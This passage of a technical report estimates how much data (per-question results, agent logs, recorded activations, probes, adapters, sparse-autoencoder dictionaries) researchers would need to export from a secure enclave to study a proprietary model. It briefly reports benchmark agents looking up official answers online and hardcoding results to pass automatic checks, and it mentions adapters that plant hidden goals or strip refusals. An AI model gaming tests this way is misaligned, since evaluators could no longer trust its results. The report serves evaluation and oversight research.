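These descriptions are consistent if the diagram shows the general method and AVERI's test released more data than that method requires. Under the method, the enclave runs only code that both parties have approved, and they can choose who receives the result, which could be a percentage or a file of answers. AVERI's staff could hardly have read the answers inside the enclave, since this kind of enclave needs an operating system with its screen, keyboard and remote login disabled. The model's answers therefore very probably left the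 enclave encrypted, for AVERI to decrypt and grade on its own machines. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* is consistent with this reading, as Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

Trask and colleagues don't report the number of prompts or the size of the outputs. If AVERI had used 10,000 prompts and received 500 tokens for each, the answers would have totaled 20 MB, or 0.002% of the example model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is probably much smaller than the example model. Google doesn't disclose its size, but the pilot ran it on a machine with a single NVIDIA H100 chip, which has 80 GB of memory. If the weights filled all of that memory, the export ratio for 10,000 answers would be 0.025%, and a budget of 0.01% would allow only 8 MB, or 4,000 answers.

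Neither account describes a cap on bytes. The parties controlled what left by approving the code. In the 2026 pilot, that check was incomplete because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model, part of which was proprietary. AVERI knew this and accepted it. A cap on bytes would not have made up for the incomplete check, because the prompts AVERI wanted to protect are short. At 100 tokens each, 10,000 prompts take up 4 MB, less than many research papers.

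### What is lost when only totals leave

An operator might prefer to release only totals, because they are easy to check and reveal little about the model. With only totals, researchers would be unable to find several kinds of error.

One kind of error comes from the grader, the person or program that decides whether each answer is correct or harmful. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are harmful. The grader catches all 200 but also mistakenly flags 1% of the 9,800 harmless answers. It will report 298 harmful answers, a rate of about 3% instead of 2%, and about a third of the flagged answers will be errors. Nobody can detect this from the total alone, but a colleague could read all 298 flagged answers in a day or two. They take up about 600 kB. To find harmful answers that the grader missed, the team would also need to export a random sample of the unflagged answers. A sample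 of 1,000 would add 2 MB.

Total scores can also make broken tasks hard to see. Kapoor and colleagues searched logs with Docent, a program that uses language models to find particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of what it flagged by hand. On three of their benchmarks, roughly 40% of the failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so some of those failures may reflect the test setup more than the model. On a benchmark of web research tasks, the logs showed eight cases of an agent finding the official answers online. In other cases, agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their programs to pass the automatic checks.

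The most serious discovery was that a customer-service benchmark's official scaffold included real test questions among the examples it showed the agent. Kapoor and colleagues learned of this only after paying for the runs, and they dropped that scaffold from their results. They might have published its results if they had seen only the scores.

Failures with the same score can also differ greatly in importance. A web agent gets a zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card details. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong card, which a safety researcher would want to know.

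Government evaluators rely on logs for similar reasons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested too many models for its staff to read every transcript, so it used AI reviewers to search them for cheating.

Reanalysis by other researchers usually needs less data than this, but it does need results for each question. Suppose Model A gets 720 of 1,000 questions right and Model B gets 700 of the same questions right. From the totals alone, the standard error of the gap, a measure of how far it might be off by chance, is about

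$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28 + 0.70 \times 0.30}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.020,$$

or two percentage points. The gap is also two points, so it could easily be luck. Now suppose the per-question results show that the models differed on only 40 questions, with A right on 30 of them and B on 10. The standard error falls to about $\sqrt{40}/1{,}000$, or 0.6 points, and the gap is more than three times as large. Model A is very probably better on questions of this kind. The extra data needed to establish this is 2,000 right-or-wrong results, which fit into 250 bytes.

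*Agent Evaluation Reliability* depends on such data, rather than an average score for each benchmark, to partly separate the effects of models and scaffolds. Agent tests are expensive, so many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark have never been run, but the existing runs share enough models and scaffolds for a statistical analysis to do this.

When nobody has released per-question results, other researchers have to repeat the tests. *Messier* (2026) describes a collection that combines results for individual tasks from many earlier releases, mostly files that the benchmarks' own authors had published. Where such data were scarce or missing, the collection's creators ran new tests with a common set of five agents, which they could do because they had access to the models. For a model in an enclave, repeating a test would mean applying for access again, perhaps after the developer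 had withdrawn the model.

A team with a tight budget could export the results of every run but full logs for only some of them. Kapoor and colleagues based their detailed figures for the three benchmarks on 1,634 logs. If those logs were of average length for their runs, they would take up about 750 MB uncompressed. A 100-byte row of results for each of the 21,730 runs would add about 2 MB. Both would fit within the 0.1% budget for the example model.

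## How much data are recorded activations?

A recording of activations is thousands of times as large as the text it comes from. The size of a recording is

$$\text{bytes} = \text{tokens} \times \text{layers recorded} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

A team that records several sites in each layer has to multiply the result by the number of sites.

For one token at one layer of the example model, the formula gives 7,168 × 2 = 14,336 bytes. Recording all 61 layers takes 874 kB per token, and recording three sites in every layer would take 2.6 MB. A recording reaches 1 TB, the size of the model's weights, after about 70 million tokens if it covers one layer, or 1.14 million if it covers all 61.

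Studies easily reach these numbers. The text of a million 500-token answers takes up 2 GB, but their activations at a single layer take up 7.2 TB, seven times the size of the model's weights.

| Budget | Tokens it holds at one layer | Tokens it holds at all 61 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (10 GB) | 700,000 | 11,400 |
| 0.1% (1 GB) | 70,000 | 1,140 |
| 0.01% (100 MB) | 7,000 | 114 |

With activations recorded at all 61 layers, the largest budget holds about 23 answers of 500 tokens each. A single finished agent conversation of 20,000 tokens would take up 17 GB.

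### A probe study at four levels of detail

Suppose a team trains a probe on 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens each, or 2 million tokens in total. The team can record activations from one layer or from all of them. At each layer, it can keep one row of activations per prompt, usually from the last token, or one row per token.

| What the team keeps | Size | Share of the weights | Smallest budget that holds it |
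|---|---|---|---|
| One row per prompt, one layer | 143 MB | 0.014% | 0.1% |
| One row per prompt, all layers | 8.7 GB | 0.87% | 1% |
| Every token, one layer | 29 GB | 2.9% | None |
| Every token, all layers | 1.75 TB | 175% | None |

The largest recording is about 12,000 times the size of the smallest, although both come from the same prompts.

The level a team needs depends on its probe. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues used several kinds. Their linear probe reads the last token's activations at a chosen layer, which corresponds to the first row of the table. Their attention probe reads nearly every token and learns which ones matter most, so it needs the data in the third row. Another probe passes the activations through a dictionary and keeps only each feature's highest value in the text.

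A team often doesn't know in advance which layer will work best, which is a good reason to want the second row.

Real probe studies can use many more prompts. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes probes trained on 168,440 samples from 29 datasets, using the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Even with one row per sample, the level of detail that produces the least data, the same study on the example model would produce 2.4 GB. This is 0.24% of the weights, which exceeds the 0.1% budget.

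Some research does need activations from every layer at many tokens. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two open-weight models with the same number of layers and the same width as the example model. They asked the models questions such as the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, and told them to answer without written reasoning. They inserted dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer. Both models answered more accurately with this filler, which suggested that they used the extra tokens to calculate.

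The activations showed what the models were calculating. In DeepSeek V3, the first atomic number appeared at the first few dots and the second a little later. When the model answered correctly, their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both atomic numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved the numbers but failed to add them. A team that kept only one row per prompt could not have traced this sequence.

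Brauer and colleagues report keeping activations from all 61 layers at between 10 and 100 tokens per question, which took about 50 MB per question. The formula gives that size for 57 tokens. Across all tasks and both models, the recordings took up about 1 TB, while the models' weights, compressed to 4 bits, took up 840 GB. Exporting the recordings from an enclave would have meant an export ratio of about 120%. The processed results, which they published, took up less than 5 GB, or 0.6% of the size of the weights.

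### Why recordings catch up with the weights so quickly

The rule of thumb that each layer of a conventional model has 12 × width² weights comes from adding up the layer's parts. In the textbook design, each layer has four width × width grids of weights for attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, and two width × (4 × width) grids for the step that processes each token separately. The attention grids hold 4 × width² weights and the other two hold 8 × width², which makes 12 × width² in total.

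Each token adds one row of activations per layer, which contains as many numbers as the model is wide. If weights and activations have the same precision, a recording of all layers matches the weights when

$$\text{tokens} \times \text{layers} \times \text{width} = 12 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}^2$$

$$\text{tokens} = 12 \times \text{width}$$

The number of layers doesn't affect the break-even point, because an extra layer increases the activations and the weights in the same proportion. For a width of 7,168, the break-even point is about 86,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. If the activations take two bytes per number and the weights take one, it falls to about 43,000 tokens.

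The rule of thumb somewhat underestimates the parameter counts of most current models. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) lists the parameters, layers and width of eight conventional models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Dividing each parameter count by layers × width² gives about 11 for Mistral Nemo, 13 for Phi-4, 15 for Llama 3.1 8B and 26 for Falcon3-10B. Part of the excess is because the rule leaves out the grids that convert tokens to activations and back.

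Dividing the published number of parameters by layers × width gives a more accurate estimate of the number of tokens at which the recorded activations are as large as the model. At equal precision, this is between 53,000 and 81,000 tokens for the eight models. The probe study above uses 2 million tokens, so a complete recording of its activations would be at least 24 times as large as any of these models.

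Recorded activations are much smaller relative to the weights in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one, because each token still produces one row of activations per layer, however many experts the layer contains. The example model has about 16 billion weights per layer, or 319 × width², compared with 12 × width² for a dense model.

This moves the break-even point from 43,000 tokens to 1.14 million, about 27 times as many. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte per weight it breaks even at about 770,000 tokens. Its recordings are the same size as Kimi K2's, but a budget of 1% would allow a third less data.

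In the probe study, a recording of one row per prompt at all layers is 0.87% of the size of the example model's weights, but it would be 23% for a conventional model with the same layers and width. A budget of 1% of the conventional model's weights would fit only the first of the four recordings. A budget tied to the size of the weights therefore favours researchers who study models with many experts, although they may need no more data than anyone else.

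### Recordings for training dictionaries

Training a dictionary requires much larger recordings than training a probe, because a dictionary has to learn many thousands of features, some of which appear only rarely in text. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind trained more than 400 dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. Each dictionary was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22.5 petabytes) of activations to disk.

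The formula reproduces their figures well. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has a width of 3,584, and the team stored each number in four bytes. For 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer, that gives

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 115 \text{ TB},$$

or 104 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues report about 100. The team recorded three sites in each of the model's 42 layers, which makes 12.8 PiB. The smaller 2-billion-parameter model, with 26 layers and a width of 2,304, adds 5.1 PiB. The total of 17.9 PiB is about 5% above the 17 PiB they report for the two models. Most of the remaining storage went to dictionaries that needed 16 billion tokens, to the 27-billion-parameter model and to a reserve of spare tokens.

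A row from the 9-billion-parameter model at four bytes per number is the same size as a row from the example model at two bytes. Activations from one layer of the example model would therefore also take up 115 TB for 8 billion tokens, or 115 times the size of the model's weights.

Google used about five times as much storage for Gemma Scope 2. The company says it stored approximately 110 PB of data and trained more than 1 trillion parameters to produce it. Google doesn't say how much of the 110 PB was activations, but they must account for nearly all of it, because 1 trillion parameters take up only 4 TB at four bytes each.

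The 110 PB were working data that Google kept during training. The company published the dictionaries and related tools, which are tiny by comparison. The 110 PB figure is therefore not evidence that a similar project in an enclave would need to export that much.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the case closest to the example model, in which the interpretability company recorded one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking over 3 billion tokens to train a dictionary. The formula gives 43 TB, and the compressed files took up about 33 TB. The compressed recording of one layer out of 61 was therefore 56 times the size of the model's 594 GB of weights.

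Goodfire recorded 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-processor machine, and estimates that ten such machines would take six hours to do the job. At that speed, one machine would produce 10 GB, the entire 1% budget for the example model, in 50 seconds.

A cap on the rate of export would also prevent researchers from sending activations out of an enclave as fast as dictionary training needs them. Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than 1 gibibyte per second from disk to train a single dictionary at full speed. That amounts to 93 TB a day, more than 900 times a cap of 100 GB a day.

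The researchers stored the activations because they estimated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically costs no more than a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Storage also let them retrain dictionaries with different settings.

A team that knows its settings in advance doesn't need to store all its activations, even inside the enclave. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes training a network on 1 billion rows from one layer of a Llama model. One program filled a fixed-size buffer with new activations, and another trained the network on them and then emptied the buffer. To check the finished network, the researchers compared its output with 50,000 real rows, each from a different document. For the example model, 50,000 rows would take up 717 MB and fit within the 0.1% budget.

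### Recordings that researchers have shared

The activation datasets that researchers released in 2026 are far smaller than those behind Gemma Scope, and their creators cut them down before publishing them. One of the largest, from *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026), is about 3 TB. It pairs the written reasoning of 11 models with their activations as they worked through 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic, so others can study how a model's internal state changes as it reasons. The models have 7 to 32 billion parameters.

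Gjølbye and colleagues kept five layers of each model and every tenth token. For a 40-layer model such as Phi-4, this keeps one row in 80. If that ratio were typical of the 11 models, the complete recordings would have taken up about 240 TB. The reduced archive is still about eight times the size of the models' weights, which total roughly 364 GB at two bytes per weight.

A useful release of activations can be small. *LatentLens* (2026) ran about 3 million short descriptions of parts of images through several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It recorded activations at eight layers, kept at most 20 activation vectors per layer for each vocabulary entry, and stored each number in one byte. This left about 2.5 million vectors, or 10 GB for a model with a width of 4,096. If the descriptions averaged five tokens, keeping the vectors for every token at four bytes per number would have taken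 about 2 TB.

*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a later paper by a different team, used activations from four models. The team downloaded LatentLens's stored activations for three of them. The release did not cover the fourth, so the team ran the text through that model, which was possible because its weights were public.

The public can browse more than 5 TB of activations, explanations and metadata on Neuronpedia, covering work by many research groups. Because that total includes more than activations, it isn't directly comparable to the other datasets.

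The way to share activations that takes the least data is to share the text and let others recompute them. *oracle-lens-data*, from the Hugging Face user agu18dec, provides conversations for download and a script that runs them through the model and saves the activations. For the example model, the text would take up about 1/3,600 as much space as the activations at one layer. But this method works only for people who have the weights, so outside researchers studying a secret model have more reason to export activations than researchers studying an open one.

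### How far a recording can shrink

Keeping activations for fewer tokens usually shrinks a recording the most. Keeping one row for a 200-token prompt, either the last token's row or the average of all 200, makes the recording 200 times smaller. A random sample of tokens shrinks it less. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) studied how much of a model's future reasoning its activations reveal. To limit storage, it kept 5% of the reasoning tokens for training with one model and 10% with another.

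The 5% sample contained 2.4 million rows per layer. With the example model, a sample that size would take up 34 GB per layer, while activations for all the tokens would take up about 690 GB. Sampling probably loses less than 95% of the information, because tokens from the same text have related activations. But a team that exports only a sample can't go back to the missing tokens to find, for example, the exact word at which a model started to lie.

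Skipping layers also reduces the amount of data. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) kept only the last token of each prompt, used every eighth layer for its probes and stored each number in 16 bits. Using every eighth layer of the example model would mean recording seven layers, so the 10,000 prompts would take up 1 GB instead of the 8.7 GB needed for all 61 layers.

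A team can shrink any recording by storing its numbers at lower precision. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) tested how much precision activations can lose before research results suffer. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 cuts a recording to about a quarter of the size, but a simple version of this reduced the accuracy of probes on two text-classification tasks by 6.1 and 5.5 percentage points.

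The damage came from a few positions in each row whose values are much larger than the rest. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so if one scale covers the whole row, most of those 16 go to the few large numbers and the others become nearly indistinguishable. Yeung fixed this by first standardizing each position (subtracting its average and dividing by its typical spread). After standardizing and then rotating the data, storing the activations in 4 bits changed probe accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point or less. Steering vectors computed from the compressed data were almost identical to the originals.

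Applied to the probe study, 4-bit storage moves two of the four recordings into a smaller budget:

| What the team keeps | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Smallest budget that holds the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row per prompt, one layer | 143 MB | 36 MB | 0.01% |
| One row per prompt, all layers | 8.7 GB | 2.2 GB | 1% |
| Every token, one layer | 29 GB | 7.2 GB | 1% |
| Every token, all layers | 1.75 TB | 437 GB | None |

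Yeung tested only two small models, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters, so a team should check that the method works on its own model before deleting the originals. Ordinary file compression shrank the standardized 4-bit data by only about another fifth.

Reducing the number of dimensions worked less well than reducing precision. When Yeung cut each row from 768 numbers to 256 with a standard statistical method, probe accuracy fell by 0.5 points on one task and 1.6 on the other. The file was also larger than the 4-bit one.

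The method of rounding can matter more than the number of bits. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) stored activations from all 16 layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over 300 million tokens. Rounding each number to 8 bits and then compressing the files cut the total from about 20 TB to around 4 TB, although the best compression ratio the paper reports, 3.6, would make it 5.5 TB. The rounding introduced an error of 12.5%, while Yeung's standardized 4-bit version had an error of about 10%. The two studies may measure error differently, but *CLT-Forge* used a single scale for each layer, and unusually large values would then increase the rounding error.

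For dictionaries, the main saving comes from reusing activations. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, varying the number of different rows while keeping total training constant. As the number of rows grew, the dictionaries reproduced more of the variation in the activations (the explained variance), with quick gains at first that then levelled off.

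A dictionary of 16,000 features trained on 20 million rows repeated 64 times did almost as well as one trained on 1.28 billion different rows. At two bytes per number, this reduces storage from 10.5 TB to 164 GB. A dictionary of 128,000 features needed about 160 million different rows, which reduced storage only by a factor of eight. Koriagin and colleagues found that the benefit of adding different rows also levelled off at other layers and in other models, although text about mathematics required more rows than Python code did. Similarly, Yeung found that at three times the baseline amount of training, replacing repeated text with new text made almost no difference to how consistently dictionaries learned the same features.

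Even with both savings, a recording for a dictionary is too large for any of the three budgets. Twenty million rows from the example model would take 287 GB at 16 bits and 72 GB at 4 bits, still seven times the 1% budget.

Some newer methods need only a million rows. *ICA Lens* (2026) applies an older statistical technique, independent component analysis, to find directions in activations without training a dictionary. It uses 1 million randomly chosen rows per layer. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) reports building simpler dictionaries from 1 million rows for Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. A million rows from the example model take up 14 GB at 16 bits, just over the 1% budget, and 3.6 GB at 4 bits.

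An ordinary dictionary trained on so few rows would be noticeably worse. In Koriagin and colleagues' smallest training runs, a 16,000-feature dictionary explained 64% of the variance when trained on 128 million different rows and 58% when trained on 1 million. For a 32,000-feature dictionary, the figure fell from 66% to 59%.

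## How large are trained probes, steering vectors and dictionaries?

The lie-detector team's linear probe has 7,169 numbers, regardless of the length of the recording it was trained on. Training software usually stores each number in four bytes, so the probe is about 29 kB, the size of ten pages of plain text. One probe for each of the 61 layers comes to 1.75 MB. The smallest of the three budgets, 100 MB, holds about 3,500 single-layer probes.

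More elaborate probes are still small. An attention probe needs one row of coefficients to weight the tokens and another to classify the result, about 57 kB in total. A probe built as a small neural network with 512 hidden units takes up about 15 MB.

A probe that reads dictionary features instead of raw activations can require a large export. With a dictionary of 65,536 features, the probe has one coefficient per feature, or 262 kB. But it also needs the half of the dictionary that detects the features, which takes up 940 MB at two bytes per number. If the team can train a probe that uses only 100 features, it needs only the rows that detect those features, which take up 1.4 MB.

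A steering vector takes up 14 kB at two bytes per number. The recipient also needs to know how to apply it. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes steering DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Steering from the first token of the reasoning failed. It worked only after R1 had written its usual opening, a remark that the user had asked a question. With some features, increasing the steering strength made R1 return to its original behaviour. The export should therefore include the layer, the starting point and the range of strengths that work, which add only a few dozen bytes.

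### Adapters

Some studies train the model further, for example to give it a hidden goal that other researchers then try to detect. A retrained copy of the model can't leave the enclave, so the team can instead train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed.

The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a grid of weights $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the adapter adds the product of two thin grids:

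$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The rank, $r$, is a small number such as 16. The adapter therefore has $r \times (m + n)$ numbers instead of $m \times n$. For a grid of 7,168 × 7,168 and a rank of 16, that is 229,376 numbers instead of 51 million.

If each layer of the example model had the standard four attention grids of that size, a rank-16 adapter for all of them would contain 56 million numbers and take up 112 MB. This is 0.011% of the size of the weights, just over the smallest budget. A rank-8 adapter would be half the size and would fit.

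If the team adapts all 384 selectable experts in each layer as well, and the experts have the same dimensions as Kimi's, a rank-16 adapter grows by about 10 billion numbers, or 20 GB. That increase alone is twice the largest budget, so a team that expects to export an adapter should probably not adapt the experts.

An adapter is useful only to someone who can load it into the original model. Even a small adapter can be dangerous, since one that removes a model's refusals may be no larger than one that changes its tone.

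### How a dictionary works

A dictionary of 65,536 features for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking takes up 1.9 GB, while Goodfire's recording of such a layer takes up 33 TB. But dictionaries are the only common research tools that can be larger than the model they describe.

Let $x$ be the row of activations for one token at one layer, with $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. A sparse autoencoder with $F$ features works in two steps:

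$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, which is the first step, multiplies the activations by $W_{\text{enc}}$, a matrix with one row of $d$ coefficients for each feature. Each row produces a score for how strongly its feature is present. The function $\sigma$ then sets nearly all the scores to zero. In Google's dictionaries, it zeroes scores that fall below a threshold learned separately for each feature during training. The dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a suite for Alibaba's Qwen models, keep only the 50 or 100 highest scores for each token.

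The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activations. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one direction of $d$ numbers per feature. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's score and adds the results to get the rebuilt row $\hat{x}$.

The encoder and decoder each contain $d \times F$ numbers. The constants $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ add $F + d$, and thresholds add another $F$ if the dictionary has them. For 65,536 features on the example model, the two grids hold 940 million numbers and everything else about 140,000, so

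$$\text{parameters} \approx 2 \times d \times F$$

The table applies this to the example model, at two bytes per number.

| Features per layer | One layer | All 61 layers | All layers as a share of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 470 MB | 29 GB | 2.9% |
| 65,536 | 1.9 GB | 115 GB | 11.5% |
| 262,144 | 7.5 GB | 459 GB | 46% |
| 1,048,576 | 30 GB | 1.8 TB | 183% |

The largest budget has room for a dictionary of 262,144 features at one layer, or for dictionaries of 65,536 features each at five layers, but not for dictionaries at every layer, even with only 16,384 features each. At four bytes per number, as in the first Gemma Scope, all these files would be twice as large.

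A dictionary for a single layer can also be about as large as the model. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier dictionaries with up to 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4 and up to 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, each trained at one layer. A dictionary with 34 million features for one layer of the example model would take up 975 GB, almost exactly the size of the model.

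### A rule for conventional models

Researchers usually choose the number of features as a multiple of the width. If that multiple is $k$, a dictionary has $F = k \times d$ features and about $2 \times d \times kd = 2kd^2$ parameters. With one dictionary at each of $L$ layers, the total is $2kLd^2$. A conventional model has about $12Ld^2$ weights, so

$$\frac{\text{parameters in the dictionaries}}{\text{parameters in the model}} = \frac{2kLd^2}{12Ld^2} = \frac{k}{6}$$

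The width and the number of layers cancel out of the ratio of dictionary parameters to model parameters. Dictionaries with six times as many features as the model's width have as many parameters as the model, whether it has one billion or a hundred billion. At 16 times the width, they have 2.7 times as many.

The result assumes that the model has no experts and has the textbook 12 × width² weights in each layer, with no extra weights for converting tokens to activations and back. It also assumes one dictionary per layer, with separate encoder and decoder grids. The ratio equals the ratio of file sizes only if the dictionaries and the model use the same number of bytes per number. With two-byte dictionaries and one-byte weights, as in the example, the file-size ratio is $k/3$.

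For a model that departs from the textbook design, the 12 can be replaced by the actual number of weights per layer divided by width². The example model's experts raise that figure to 319, so the ratio of dictionary parameters to model parameters falls to about $k/160$, and the ratio of bytes to about $k/80$. Dictionaries at every layer would take up as many bytes as the example model if each had about 570,000 features, compared with about 21,500 for a conventional model with the same number of layers and the same width.

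### Checking the rule against released dictionaries

Suites that cover every layer with dictionaries of the same size provide the cleanest check. *Qwen-Scope* does this for five dense models and two mixture-of-experts models. *REINS-SAE*, a set of dictionaries released with a 2026 paper on steering refusals, does it at eight times the width.

Llama Scope (He et al.) is larger, with 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the model's 32 layers has two dictionaries at each of four positions, one with 8 times as many features as the model's width and one with 32 times as many. The dictionaries at three of the positions rebuild activations. Those at the fourth are transcoders, which imitate one step of the layer's computation and have about as many parameters as the other dictionaries with the same number of features.

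The last column below is a count based on the published layers, widths and numbers of features, divided by the model size given in each model's name. For Llama Scope, the count covers one position per layer.

| Suite and model | Features as a multiple of width ($k$) | Ratio predicted by $k/6$ | Counted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *REINS-SAE*, Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
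| He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3-8B | 16 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3.5-27B | 16 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3-30B (experts) | 16 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3-30B (experts) | 64 | 10.7 | 0.9 |

For the conventional models, the counted ratio is about 60% to 90% of the predicted ratio. The rule overestimates because most current models have more than the textbook 12 × width² weights per layer. Llama 3.1 8B has about 15 × width², and using that figure lowers the predicted ratio for its smaller dictionaries from 1.3 to 1.1, which matches the count. For the model with experts, the rule overestimates the ratio by a factor of about 12, as expected.

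A whole suite of dictionaries is much larger than these ratios suggest, because it covers several positions, sizes and levels of sparsity. The 256 Llama Scope dictionaries together have about 172 billion parameters, 21 times as many as the model.

The same method reproduces the totals for Google's first Gemma Scope release. Lieberum and colleagues report that their more than 400 dictionaries have over 30 million features and hundreds of billions of parameters. The models, layers, positions and dictionary sizes they list add up to 431 dictionaries with 34 million features, or about 217 billion parameters if every position is as wide as the model. They also released most dictionaries at several levels of sparsity, for a total of over 2,000 files. If the extra versions are spread evenly across dictionary sizes, the full release has about 1 trillion parameters.

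Google reports more than a trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer of the five base models has dictionaries at three positions and a transcoder, each in two sizes, with about 16,000 and 262,000 features. Counting each of these once gives 1.4 trillion parameters, more than 30 times as many as the five models have together.

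But Google also made each dictionary at two levels of sparsity, built the transcoders in two designs, and repeated everything for the chat versions of the models. Counting all of these, the release has roughly 7 trillion parameters, so Google probably included only one version of each dictionary in its figure.

### Transcoders and cross-layer dictionaries

An ordinary dictionary shows which features are present at a layer but not how the model computed them. To follow the computation, researchers use transcoders, which read the activations just before the step that processes each token separately and predict that step's output. Because a transcoder replaces the step with a few active features, researchers can trace how a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in a later one.

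A basic transcoder has the same number of parameters as a dictionary, $2 \times d \times F$. Google found that transcoders work better with a skip connection, an extra $d \times d$ grid that handles the linear part of the step directly. For the example model, this grid adds 103 MB per layer, or 6.3 GB over 61 layers, enough on its own to use more than half the largest budget.

Transcoders may also need closer review before release. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of their features closely match single neurons in the original model. A transcoder could therefore contain close copies of some of the model's weights, which is relevant to how much of it should count against a budget.

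Cross-layer transcoders are much larger. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each feature reads from one layer but writes to that layer and every later one. One feature can then represent a concept that persists through the model, replacing dozens of near-copies and making the graphs simpler. On a personal blog explaining the method, Chugh gives the average path through a graph as 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders.

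The price is a separate decoder direction for every layer the feature writes to. In the example model, a feature in the first layer needs 61 of them and a feature in the last layer needs one. With $F$ features at each of $L$ layers, the encoders hold $L$ rows per set of features and the decoders hold $L(L+1)/2$:

$$\text{parameters} \approx d \times F \times \left( L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2} \right) = d \times F \times \frac{L(L+3)}{2}$$

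Ordinary transcoders have $2 \times d \times F \times L$ parameters, so the cross-layer version is $(L+3)/4$ times as large, or 16 times for a model with 61 layers. With 65,536 features per layer, ordinary transcoders for the example model take up 115 GB. A cross-layer transcoder takes up 1.8 TB, as much as ordinary dictionaries with a million features per layer.

A cross-layer transcoder has $k(L+3)/24$ times as many parameters as the conventional model it is trained on. The number of layers no longer cancels, so this ratio grows with the model's depth.

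Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with 65,536 features at each of 16 layers. By the formula, the transcoder has about 20 billion parameters, more than 15 times as many as the model. Google trained cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models. For the larger ones, it offers crosscoders that link just four layers.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 300,000 to 30 million features in total. If the features were spread evenly over the example model's layers, transcoders of these sizes would take up 138 GB to 14 TB, or 14% to 1,400% of the size of the model's weights.

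Adding features to a dictionary brings diminishing returns. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) found that each doubling of the number of features reduced the share of variation that a cross-layer transcoder failed to reproduce by about 11%. Going from the smallest size tested, 8,192 features, to the largest, 32,768, makes the file four times as large and reduces the unexplained share by about a fifth. Ordinary dictionaries improved at a similar rate. A team with a tight export limit can therefore choose a smaller dictionary and lose less accuracy than the difference in file size suggests, although the features it loses may be the rare ones.

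### Exporting part of a dictionary

Few users need a dictionary at every layer. Google recommends its four-layer selection with about 64,000 or 256,000 features, unless the user wants to trace complete computations. For four layers of the example model, dictionaries with 65,536 features each take up 7.5 GB in total, which fits the largest budget, but dictionaries with 262,144 features each take up 30 GB, which exceeds it.

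For tracing computations, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends transcoders with skip connections at all layers, and suggests using 16,000 features if more would take too much compute. For the example model, the 16,000-feature set is 35 GB, or 3.5% of the size of the weights.

Each layer's dictionary works independently, so a team can export one without the rest. Decode Research, which maintains software for loading dictionaries, lists the 64 layers of the Qwen3.5-27B suite as separate entries with 81,920 features each. At two bytes per number, one layer's dictionary takes up 1.7 GB and the full set takes up 107 GB.

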